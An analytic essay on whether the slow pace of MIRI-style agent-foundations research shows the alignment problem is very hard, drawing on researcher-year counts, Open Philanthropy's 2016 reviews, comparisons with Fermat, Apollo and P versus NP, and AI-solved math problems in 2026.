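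Judging the difficulty of agent foundations by its pace requires knowing how much progress researchers have made and how much they need to make in total. People who know the field well disagree about the progress so far and have hardly any idea of the total.

### The main results

MIRI's best-known result is about uncertainty over mathematical facts. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the digit of π in position 10^100, which nobody can calculate. Under ordinary probability theory, the probability that this digit is 7 must be either 0 or 1, but a sensible person would put it at 1 in 10.

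*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016, gives a standard for such judgments. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs with fixed betting strategies. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If shares in "this distant digit is a 7" sell for 20 cents, a trader could sell them for one digit after another, pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them, and make 10 cents a share on average, indefinitely. To stop this, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents. Other traders profit from contradictions, for example by selling both a claim and its negation when the two prices add up to more than a dollar.

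Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard, and proved that many other desirable properties follow. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees are about the long run, so we can't use them to work out how good its probabilities are after a given amount of computation.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, deals with decisions that others can predict or copy. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right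 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. An agent that reasons causally still takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

Evidential decision theory, which picks whichever action would be the best news, gets Newcomb's problem right but fails in medical versions. If a gene causes both a disease and a liking for some harmless habit, the theory recommends giving up the habit, which does nothing for health. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) lists questions MIRI had already answered, including one whose answer is a simple rule that beats both theories on their weak cases. The rule works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and nobody has a general way to draw that diagram from a program's code.

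*Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated essays by Abram Demski and Garrabrant from 2018, describes the problems without claiming to solve them. Someone playing a video game sits outside the game and can, in principle, hold a complete model of it. An embedded agent is part of its world, smaller than it, and made of parts that the world can change. Demski and Garrabrant traced four groups of problems to this: making decisions, modelling a world too big to represent in full, trusting successors, and stopping the agent's own parts from working against the whole. Garrabrant has said he started with the problems MIRI was already studying and tried to explain why anyone would care about them.

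Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, offer a new way to work out from data which of two things came first. Suppose a machine runs 80% of the time, and a sensor that reports on it is wrong 10% of the time, whether the machine is running or stopped. The error rate still differs between the two reports, because a report of "running" is wrong about 3% of the time and a report of "stopped" about 31%. From this pattern, the method can be used to infer that the machine's state came before the report. The usual techniques, which Judea Pearl developed, can't find a direction from the state and the report alone, because they leave out a third variable, whether the two match. Garrabrant's theory covers only finite sets, and he left a practical procedure for real data to later work.

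Soares's 2016 list also included two results in game theory. Andrew Critch showed that two different programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without becoming easy to exploit. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein solved the grain of truth problem by finding a large class of strategies for players who are all learning about one another, such that each player gives some probability to what the others actually do.

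Researchers were still building on this work in 2025. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, with Leike and Taylor, extended the grain of truth result to a much wider range of games. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can be sure of translating its concepts into those of another agent that makes the same predictions. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, in a simplified class of environments, any agent that can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its behaviour. Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much an agent loses while it learns, even when its hypotheses describe the world only partly. None of these results shows how to build a trustworthy AI system, but they suggest that the field has not run out of ideas.

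### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

The most careful outside attempt to judge the pace came before most of these results. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months and reviewed five items:

- a proof-checking tool by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that can reason about its own proofs
- an unfinished draft by Kosoy on approximate answers to hard computations
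- *Inductive Coherence*, on keeping probabilities consistent with logic
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning to predict computations whose results arrive later and later
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

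The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the proof-checking tool, and their opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. The reviewed output as a whole was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

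Some reviewers also estimated how long others would need to get the same results. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, one thought an expert could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks and write up a correct proof in a month or two. Another thought "a day or two" would be enough for a competent graduate student. The reviewer of the proof-checking tool guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that Fallenstein and Kumar had needed less than a year of combined work. Their tool lets a system approve a chain of replacements of any chosen length, though longer chains require stronger mathematical assumptions. They had not yet tried it on a program that replaces itself.

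If the 18 months ran from January 2015 to June 2016, MIRI's staff spent about 6.3 researcher-years on agent foundations in that time by the narrow count, and about 11.5 by the broad one. One to three student-years is about a sixth to a half of the narrow figure, or a tenth to a quarter of the broad one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI, because its researchers also produced work that Open Philanthropy didn't review, recruited colleagues and taught at workshops.

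Even taken at face value, the comparison is weak evidence that the problems are hard, because it compares MIRI's output with a student's, not with the amount of work the problems need. If all 40 of MIRI's researcher-years were as unproductive as the review implies, they would equal between 6 and 19 student-years, so the effort would have been even smaller than it looks.

The advisers also generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. These doubts about relevance may be a good reason not to fund the research, but they have no bearing on how hard the problems are.

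The review did affect how much work people did on these problems. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Five more researchers for two years would have added 10 researcher-years, a quarter of MIRI's eventual total on the narrow count. The slow progress and the small effort are therefore linked, because one funder's low opinion of the progress helped keep the effort small.

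### MIRI's predictions and objections

Before the reviews came in, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his own odds on whether outside reviewers would call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both saw little significance; one found gaps in the main proof |
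| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-checking tool | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |

By these odds, he expected fewer than one good verdict across the four papers, so the overall result was close to his forecast. He was wrong about some details. He gave the proof-checking tool only a 10% chance of success with reviewers, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. A reviewer wrote that its validity "cannot be established" from the proof as it stood, but suspected the proof could be fixed. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

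MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this was right, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of good work in an unfamiliar field and by 98% of poor work. An unfavourable review would then favour the hypothesis that the work is poor by only 1.09 to 1. But anyone doing poor work could make the same prediction, so the fact that it came true doesn't show that the bad reviews were undeserved.

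The choice of papers was another problem. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write, since he was one of its advisers. These reasons made sense for a funder, but they make the sample a poor guide to what the whole team could do. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, which left room in his list of five for the grain of truth paper. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good verdict, higher than any of the others, but it wasn't among the five items that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

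Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn from patterns. Surprisingly, the simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and trying to combine them produced logical induction. When announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) wrote that the two papers "led directly" to this more significant result. No outside reviewer saw it, because it was still confidential when Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews, and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

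Yudkowsky objected to judging such work by how difficult it looks. In comments that Soares published with his reply, he wrote that progress at this stage mostly means conceptual clarity. His example was an AI system's off switch, which many people had joked might be dangerous to hold. Stuart Armstrong then proposed a way to make a system indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. The proposal failed completely, but afterwards people could see an exact open problem instead of just a joke. Yudkowsky expected that techniques that could eventually go into a safe AI would have "very simple cores", which a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would consider obvious. He thought complicated proofs were a sign that MIRI was still flailing around.

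This argument has some merit, because rederiving a result takes much less time than thinking of the question, and the reviewers were estimating time for people already "working on these questions". But it is also rather convenient for MIRI. If simple results count as deep and complicated ones count as honest confusion, an outsider cannot recognise slow progress. Some later test, such as whether other researchers can build on the ideas, has to separate the simple ones that mattered from the rest.

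Logical induction soon passed a test of this kind. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) called it the year's biggest news and noted that new researchers had made some of the most notable contributions. Garrabrant had been on staff for only nine months when the paper came out. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded largely because of a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

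After weighing its advisers' views, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The grant was also easier to justify because Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the area by then and worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI. It went on to give MIRI about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The case for MIRI's research changed considerably in one year, mostly because another qualified person read another paper, which suggests that expert impressions of the field's pace depend heavily on which expert reads which result.

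### The 2025 exchange on pace

The disagreement came up again in early 2025, this time among people sympathetic to the field. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that the movement to slow AI had so far only sped it up. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, posted the essay there. One reader said in the discussion that the point of slowing AI was to allow more time for technical research, which builds up year by year. Pace replied that he had become pessimistic about solving the technical problems "even given 100 years of work on them".

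Pace credited the field with real progress over ten years and named several results, including logical induction and *Embedded Agency*. But he didn't feel these were on track to be "a clear ~10% of the work needed". He was also discouraged by alignment research as a whole, which by his estimate had grown about a hundredfold and had mostly avoided the real problems. If he could build a research field himself, scale it slowly and shape its culture over a century, he would give it perhaps a 25% chance of success. He said he wasn't firmly committed to any of this and wasn't sure it made sense to treat progress as linear.

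Another commenter was fairly pleased with the same decade's progress. Their examples included natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell's mathematical version of shared concepts), a better understanding of how a mind with limited computing power can generalise from old data to new, early theories of what neural networks learn, and the 2019 paper that explained how a trained system might end up pursuing goals of its own. In a normal scientific field with no deadline, this commenter "would feel very good about our progress", especially given how small the field was. They were still pessimistic because they expected advanced AI to arrive too soon.

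Pace and the commenter were counting different things. Much of the commenter's list comes from neural network research by people who are in neither the narrow nor the broad count. Anyone who credits agent foundations with those results also has to count the researcher-years spent on them, which would raise the total and make the progress per researcher-year less impressive. Pace's examples fit the narrow count much better.

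Suppose Pace is right and progress adds up linearly. By early 2025, the narrow count was about 70 researcher-years. If those years achieved a tenth of the work, the whole job needs 700 researcher-years in total. The table shows this case and two more pessimistic ones, assuming people can divide the remaining work freely among themselves.

| Share of the work done | Total needed | Time left with 12 researchers | Time left with 500 researchers |
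|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 researcher-years | 53 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 7,000 researcher-years | 580 years | 14 years |
| 0.1% | 70,000 researcher-years | 5,800 years | 140 years |

With 12 full-time researchers, roughly the number outside MIRI in 2025, all three rows look hopeless. With 500, the first two look manageable, unless much of the work has to be done in sequence. Pace doubted that the field was clearly a tenth of the way there, which rules out only totals below about 700 researcher-years. His low odds of success even given a century depend on other beliefs, mainly that new recruits will drift to other questions and that the necessary concepts may never arrive.

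### Whether MIRI was working on the right things

Progress on a problem can also be slow because researchers spend most of their time on something else. Wentworth, who admires MIRI's work, has argued that for most of its history it concentrated on how agents reason about themselves, rather than on a general theory of agency that would apply to bacteria as well as to people and AI systems. He expects self-reasoning to become much easier to understand once the rest of the theory is in place. He therefore doesn't regard MIRI's slow progress as strong evidence that the field is hard, and he reported finding the general theory quite tractable when he worked on it directly.

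Garrabrant, who was behind several of MIRI's best results, answered that the aims were close enough for MIRI's record to count. He thought Wentworth should learn at least as much from it as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for half as long. But he considered the record too short to call for a large change of mind, since by his estimate MIRI had averaged only about four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough to judge. The narrow count also assumes a team of four for the later years.

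Kosoy, whose research MIRI used to fund, blames MIRI's methods more than its aims. Kosoy thinks MIRI made important progress but could have made much more if it had been less of an echo chamber, better organised and more attentive to earlier research. Kosoy named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory as subjects MIRI neglected, and said it had a "not invented here" mindset. Kosoy also thinks MIRI's later pessimism was overconfident and discouraged others, because many people took its admission of defeat to mean that the whole approach was doomed.

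Kosoy has a stake in this, since CORAL's agenda is built on learning theory. But the 2016 reviews support the complaint. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* listed more than a decade of papers on learning from delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed, and said the paper could have used the existing framework. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted a comparison with 1960s work on how a learner can identify a language from examples. Another pointed to research on the complexity of proofs. The first *Inductive Coherence* reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area.

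Soares partly accepted this. He admitted that the notation in *Asymptotic Convergence* was more unusual than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". But he pointed out that the simple standard method one reviewer recommended fails on an example in the paper. He said MIRI deliberately chose odd problems because established fields were already solving the accessible problems in their own areas. Some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual tools without being very hard. Logical induction is decent evidence for his strategy, since it grew out of two papers that specialists found strange and minor.

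If Kosoy is right, MIRI spent some of its researcher-years rediscovering known methods or working without them, and a better-read team would have gone faster on the same problems. The slow pace would then be partly due to how MIRI worked, and would make the problems look harder than they are.

### Measuring pace without a known end point

Suppose the main results are logical induction, functional decision theory, *Embedded Agency* and finite factored sets. All four were public by the end of 2021, when the narrow count was about 40 researcher-years, so the field had produced about one such result every ten researcher-years. If such results arrive at random at a steady rate, four results are compatible with a wide range of rates, from one every 4 researcher-years to one every 37.

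Nobody can measure how many more such results a solution needs. At the same range of rates, a solution that takes ten results in total would need between 40 and 370 researcher-years, and one that takes a hundred would need 400 to 3,700. The choice of the four results is also debatable. One is a list of problems, which an unsympathetic reader could leave out, and Wentworth might want to add several results of his own.

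The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful too, because a new concept can very quickly turn scattered attempts into a theory. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. In April 2016 MIRI had two partial methods that didn't fit together, and by September it had logical induction. Progress on this problem would have looked almost nonexistent in March 2016 and fast that autumn. Open Philanthropy's 18 months ended during this change, which is partly why its 2016 and 2017 assessments differ so much.

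Pace is still informative even though concepts can arrive suddenly. A handful of people in agent foundations produced results fairly regularly, and some of those results led to others. A field that produced nothing in 40 researcher-years would be more likely to lack a workable approach. This record makes it less likely that the problems are entirely beyond human reach. It also counts against the most optimistic view, that the field needed only one or two good ideas, because it has had several and its central questions remain open.

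Progress can also make the end look further away. A reader of MIRI's earlier papers could have taken decision theory, mathematical uncertainty and trust in successors for three separate puzzles. *Embedded Agency* presented them as parts of a longer list of connected problems, some of which hardly anyone had started on. Researchers understood the work better the year it came out, but the share of the known work they had finished probably fell.

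## How the total compares with work on other hard problems

Ninety-five researcher-years is about as much work as 19 people put into their doctorates, at five years each, or as a university department of 50 researchers does in two years. That seems small, but agent foundations might have needed only a small effort, so we need to compare the total with the work that other hard problems took.

*How hard a problem is alignment* is the most direct attempt at an answer. It starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that ranks possible difficulties of AI safety from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The paper uses chatbots to estimate the person-years spent on each of these three and on AI safety itself. Person-years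 include any full-time work, such as building rockets, so many of them are not researcher-years.

| Effort | Person-years | Multiple of the narrow count (95) | Multiple of the broad count (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 | 32–63 | 11–21 |
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 160–320 | 54–107 |
| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 35,000–39,000 | 12,000–13,000 |
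| All AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 | 38–280 | 13–96 |

Agent foundations looks tiny next to all four. These are rough guesses, though, and some of them compare quite different kinds of work.

### Checking the chatbots' estimates

The Apollo figure is the easiest to check. By NASA's usual count, about 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak in the mid-1960s. The chatbot's figure for NASA alone, 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years, equals eight or nine years of work at that peak staffing. NASA took about 14 years to build up its workforce, reach the Moon and wind down, so the estimate is about the right size. But nearly all those people were designing, building and testing hardware. The chatbot's estimate for the pioneers and theorists of rocketry up to 1945, outside the German V-2 programme, is 250 to 350 person-years, which is close to the broad count for agent foundations.

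The steam engine figure includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, but that comes to 22,500 to 67,500. The 10,000 to 20,000 estimate could be about right if there were very few inspectors at first. But inspecting boilers isn't research, so a better comparison for agent foundations is the science of thermodynamics, which Carnot, Joule, Clausius and others developed between 1820 and 1880. The chatbot put that at 500 to 1,200 person-years, which is 5 to 13 times the narrow count and much smaller than the gap in the table.

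The chatbots' estimates differed most for AI safety. One of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000, although both started from the same public list of safety organisations. The difference came mostly from how much each chatbot added for people missing from the list. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference, so he or she kept the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates.

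We can check this range against the list, which had about 620 technical full-time equivalents in September 2025. If the field had grown by 20% to 30% a year until then, its total would be between 2,700 and 3,700 researcher-years, which supports the low end of the range. To reach 27,000, the field would have to be seven to ten times as large as the list. At the author's middle estimate of 10,000, agent foundations is about 1% of all work on AI safety, which fits the 1.3% of current staff on the list who work at agent foundations groups.

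For P versus NP, the estimate implies an average of 55 to 110 people working full time for 55 years. It depends mostly on how much neighbouring work in complexity theory one includes, so the fairer comparison is with the broad count for agent foundations. A count as strict as the narrow one, limited to people paid mainly to work on P versus NP itself, would be much lower, possibly in the hundreds of researcher-years.

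### Other fields after 95 researcher-years

The post also compares how far each field had got when it had received as much work as AI safety has now. For agent foundations, the equivalent point is 95 researcher-years. At 55 to 110 people a year, P versus NP reached that point within two years of Stephen Cook's stating it in 1971. Complexity theorists have ruled out three general lines of attack on the problem, all after 1973. Steam engine safety reached 95 person-years some time before 1820, when thermodynamics did not yet exist. Rocketry probably reached it around 1920, a few years before Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket.

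Rocketry's results in 1920 were a very poor guide to what it would later achieve. P versus NP is still open after thousands of researcher-years, and complexity theorists regard it as extremely hard. But their best evidence of its difficulty is the theorems showing why certain methods can't work, and that evidence doesn't depend on a count of researcher-years.

Olah's examples, however, are biased toward large efforts. The steam engine and Apollo are famous partly because they were so large, and nobody would put a problem that took 50 researcher-years on such a scale. The comparison therefore shows that some hard problems need thousands of researcher-years, but not that hard problems usually do. It also shows that agent foundations has had too little work for us to tell whether its problems need that much.

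The author also doubts that person-years are the right measure at the hard end of the scale. Problems harder than Apollo, in the author's view, are difficult because they need a new way of thinking, which money and staff can't easily produce. People who put alignment in the same class as P versus NP often believe it needs such an abstract advance, possibly from agent foundations. The author finds this a little implausible and expects AI safety to be more like air safety, where engineers add many layers of precautions.

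### Wiles and Einstein

Some major problems took one person, with some help, less than a decade to solve. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles started working on it in 1986, mostly alone and in secret. He announced a proof in 1993 and repaired a serious gap in it in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. The proof took eight or nine researcher-years, less than a tenth of the narrow count for agent foundations. Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 while working full time at the Swiss patent office. General relativity took him from 1907 to 1915, with help on the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann.

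If one person can do this in eight years, 95 researcher-years is not obviously too few, but both men built on a great deal of earlier work. Fermat stated his theorem around 1637. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet connected it to a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of cubic equations, which had grown out of the work of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s. Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to settle the theorem, using tools that many other number theorists had built. If 20 people, which is a guess, had worked full time on those tools for 30 years, they would have spent 600 researcher-years, and Wiles's own years may have been a small part of the total.

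Einstein likewise had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, Lorentz's formulas, and the failure of every attempt to detect the ether. For general relativity he could use Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which was already half a century old.

But we have to count both sides by the same rule. The agent foundations totals leave out general work in logic and decision theory, so a matching total for Fermat should leave out most general work on elliptic curves. It should include everyone who worked on the theorem itself, including Sophie Germain and Ernst Kummer, who proved important special cases in the nineteenth century, and Frey and Ribet, who found the approach that Wiles used. Wiles worked at the end of this long effort, while the 95 researcher-years in agent foundations came at the beginning of the field, when researchers were still working out what to ask.

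Looking only at successes also makes quick solutions seem more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 able people each spend eight years on a famous problem, and each has a 1% chance of solving it. About ten will succeed and appear in the history books. A reader who knows only those ten might conclude that eight years of an able person's time is usually enough, though about 990 others spent as long and failed.

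Einstein belongs on both lists. He spent much of the last 30 years of his life looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one. Anyone judging only by his work in 1905 and 1915 would have expected him to succeed. The conjectures that Bergal collected are a better guide to the usual case because they include unsolved ones. Half of the conjectures she collected were still open after more than a century.

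The argument from slow progress works only if 95 researcher-years should have been enough to solve problems of ordinary difficulty. The cases of Wiles and Einstein show only that so few years can be enough when the right person works on a problem after the right preparation. Because such cases happen, the lack of a solution is slightly stronger evidence that the problems are unusually hard than it would otherwise be, but they don't come close to showing that success should have been expected.

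### Long-open problems in 2026

In 2026, AI suddenly added a large amount of work on old open problems in mathematics. This was close to an experiment on why those problems had stayed open. If the main reason was that too few people had tried them, the extra work should have solved many.

djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. The best-known is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models.

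OpenAI released the largest batch on October 6. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results by problem into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) noted that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

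*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 problems. The model fully solved 63% of them (about 234, or 6% of all the problems it tried) and settled special cases of another 27%, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just finding exceptions that people had missed. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% this time, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems are chosen.

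Some of the solved problems had received little attention. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier. Those had counted as "open" only because nobody had connected the answer to the question. When AI systems began solving Erdős problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raised the question of how hard people had tried to solve them before.

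Researchers had tried very hard to solve other problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can approximate the best solution even slightly better than current methods do. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The same release included a proof that programs with very little memory gain nothing from random numbers. Nearly everyone had expected this, but a whole community of researchers had been unable to prove it.

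In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary, non-quantum answers. Most experts thought it could not, but the model proved that it can. More researchers might not have helped much if they had all been trying to prove the wrong answer.

### Why the AI results don't separate effort from ability

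We can't tell from the AI results whether these problems had needed more work or greater ability, because the AI models supplied both. In the formal model, a large increase in either would produce the same wave of solutions.

A model can produce a lot of reasoning in the three hours that each result took. Leech and colleagues put it very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, which are words and parts of words. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work to produce as much. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the 4,000 problems together received the equivalent of 170 to 3,300 researcher-years. By this crude conversion, OpenAI put more work into one batch of problems than has gone into agent foundations on the narrow count.

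The model may just as plausibly have succeeded because it was better than the people who had tried. It was probably trained on far more mathematics than any one person could read, which makes it easier to combine methods from distant subjects. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues noted that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A human expert might have found this combination after enough years of searching, or might never have thought of it.

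Not every result came from existing methods. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the October release, observed that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. But Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code", though she thought there might be a more natural proof using an idea people already had.

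To separate effort from ability, someone would have to vary one and hold the other fixed. If the same model keeps solving more problems as it gets more hours, those problems had needed more work. If extra hours help little and a better model solves the rest, the remaining problems had needed a more able solver. OpenAI released the average computing time and the number of problems it had tried, but these figures are not enough for either comparison.

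AI solutions also don't show that a problem was easy for people. Without AI, the Unique Games Conjecture might have taken people another thousand researcher-years. But we have learned that a problem can resist able people for decades and still be solvable from what is already known, so we should be more cautious about treating any long-open problem, including those of agent foundations, as nearly impossible.

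The results are also evidence about whether research needs a fixed amount of calendar time. Before this release, OpenAI had used a swarm of 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. If an hour of an agent's work were equal to an hour of a person's, a swarm of that size would do 95 researcher-years of work in 19 hours. But models start with what people learned during the decades when the problems were open, so their speed doesn't show that those decades were unnecessary.

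### Exact questions and vague ones

All of these successes were on problems that someone had already stated precisely. Aaronson wrote that everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same boat. When a problem is stated precisely, a model can try an approach, find the mistake and try again without asking anyone what would count as an answer. A proof checker can then confirm the result. In OpenAI's release, 42% of the problems came with complete computer-checked proofs.

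Much of agent foundations isn't like this. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, one commenter thought that many of the field's problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". Their example was the question of what would happen if a program did something that it provably doesn't do. Researchers first have to decide which properties an answer should have, and that takes philosophy as well as mathematics. With the wrong properties, a model could prove a correct theorem that has nothing to do with AI. The commenter also thought some of the precise problems were hard because programs are so varied that it is difficult to prove anything general about them.

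Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously too, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, so the difference is one of degree. But Bloom was choosing between readings of a fairly clear question, whereas agent foundations researchers often disagree about what the question is.

Someone else in the discussion doubted that anyone could direct mathematicians to the parts of alignment that matter. They thought that even three times the alignment research they knew of from the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. If we use the chatbots' range for AI safety, three times that research is between 11,000 and 81,000 person-years. This view is pessimistic, but the minimum it implies is comparable to the work on steam engine safety and tiny next to the work on Apollo.

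Parts of agent foundations are already precise enough to give to a model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, describes open problems about programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell have collected some of these problems, and for some pairs of programs they have conjectured the outcome but not proved it. The survey also presents a question from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. When people let AI agents play a game for them, can they change the agents' options and incentives so that no person ends up worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play?

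AI has already helped to write such questions. While the survey was in progress, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which its author released for mathematicians to work on. This could help a field that has few exact questions, but somebody has to judge which of them matter. If a model proved one of the conjectures about programs that read each other's code, researchers would still have to decide whether real AI systems will ever interact that way.

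## Whether the record shows a lack of ability

Yudkowsky and Soares think that solving alignment is beyond today's researchers, and that humanity should make some people smarter before it tries again. Most of their reasons have little to do with MIRI's failure to solve agent foundations. The reasons that do depend on that failure are weak, because so few people worked on the problems.

### The case for human enhancement

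Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest case on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they wrote that alignment doesn't look unsolvable to them, but that they don't trust people to know whether they have solved it. They compared the situation to alchemy. A physicist who can turn lead into gold by altering the atom's nucleus knows how to do it, while an alchemist only thought he knew. Knowing ought to feel different from only thinking you know, but alchemists kept mistaking one for the other. Scientists, they added, still hold on to pet theories until experiments have refuted them several times, and sometimes even after that.

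People usually survive such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a serious mistake with superintelligent AI to kill everyone. A solution would therefore have to work "on the first critical try", they write in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders. Their example of such success is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

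They are much less sure that enhancement is feasible, and they recommend it as one option among several. They also don't expect enhanced people to compete with AI, as they explained in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*. They want governments to halt frontier AI development first, because even enhanced researchers would probably fail under the pressure of a race.

When Kosoy asked how the enhanced researchers would solve the problem, Yudkowsky answered that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". A reader objected that no science makes newcomers rediscover its foundations. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics, but they did useful work once someone else had. If alignment is similar, it may need only a few exceptional people to create the theory and a larger number of good ones to extend it.

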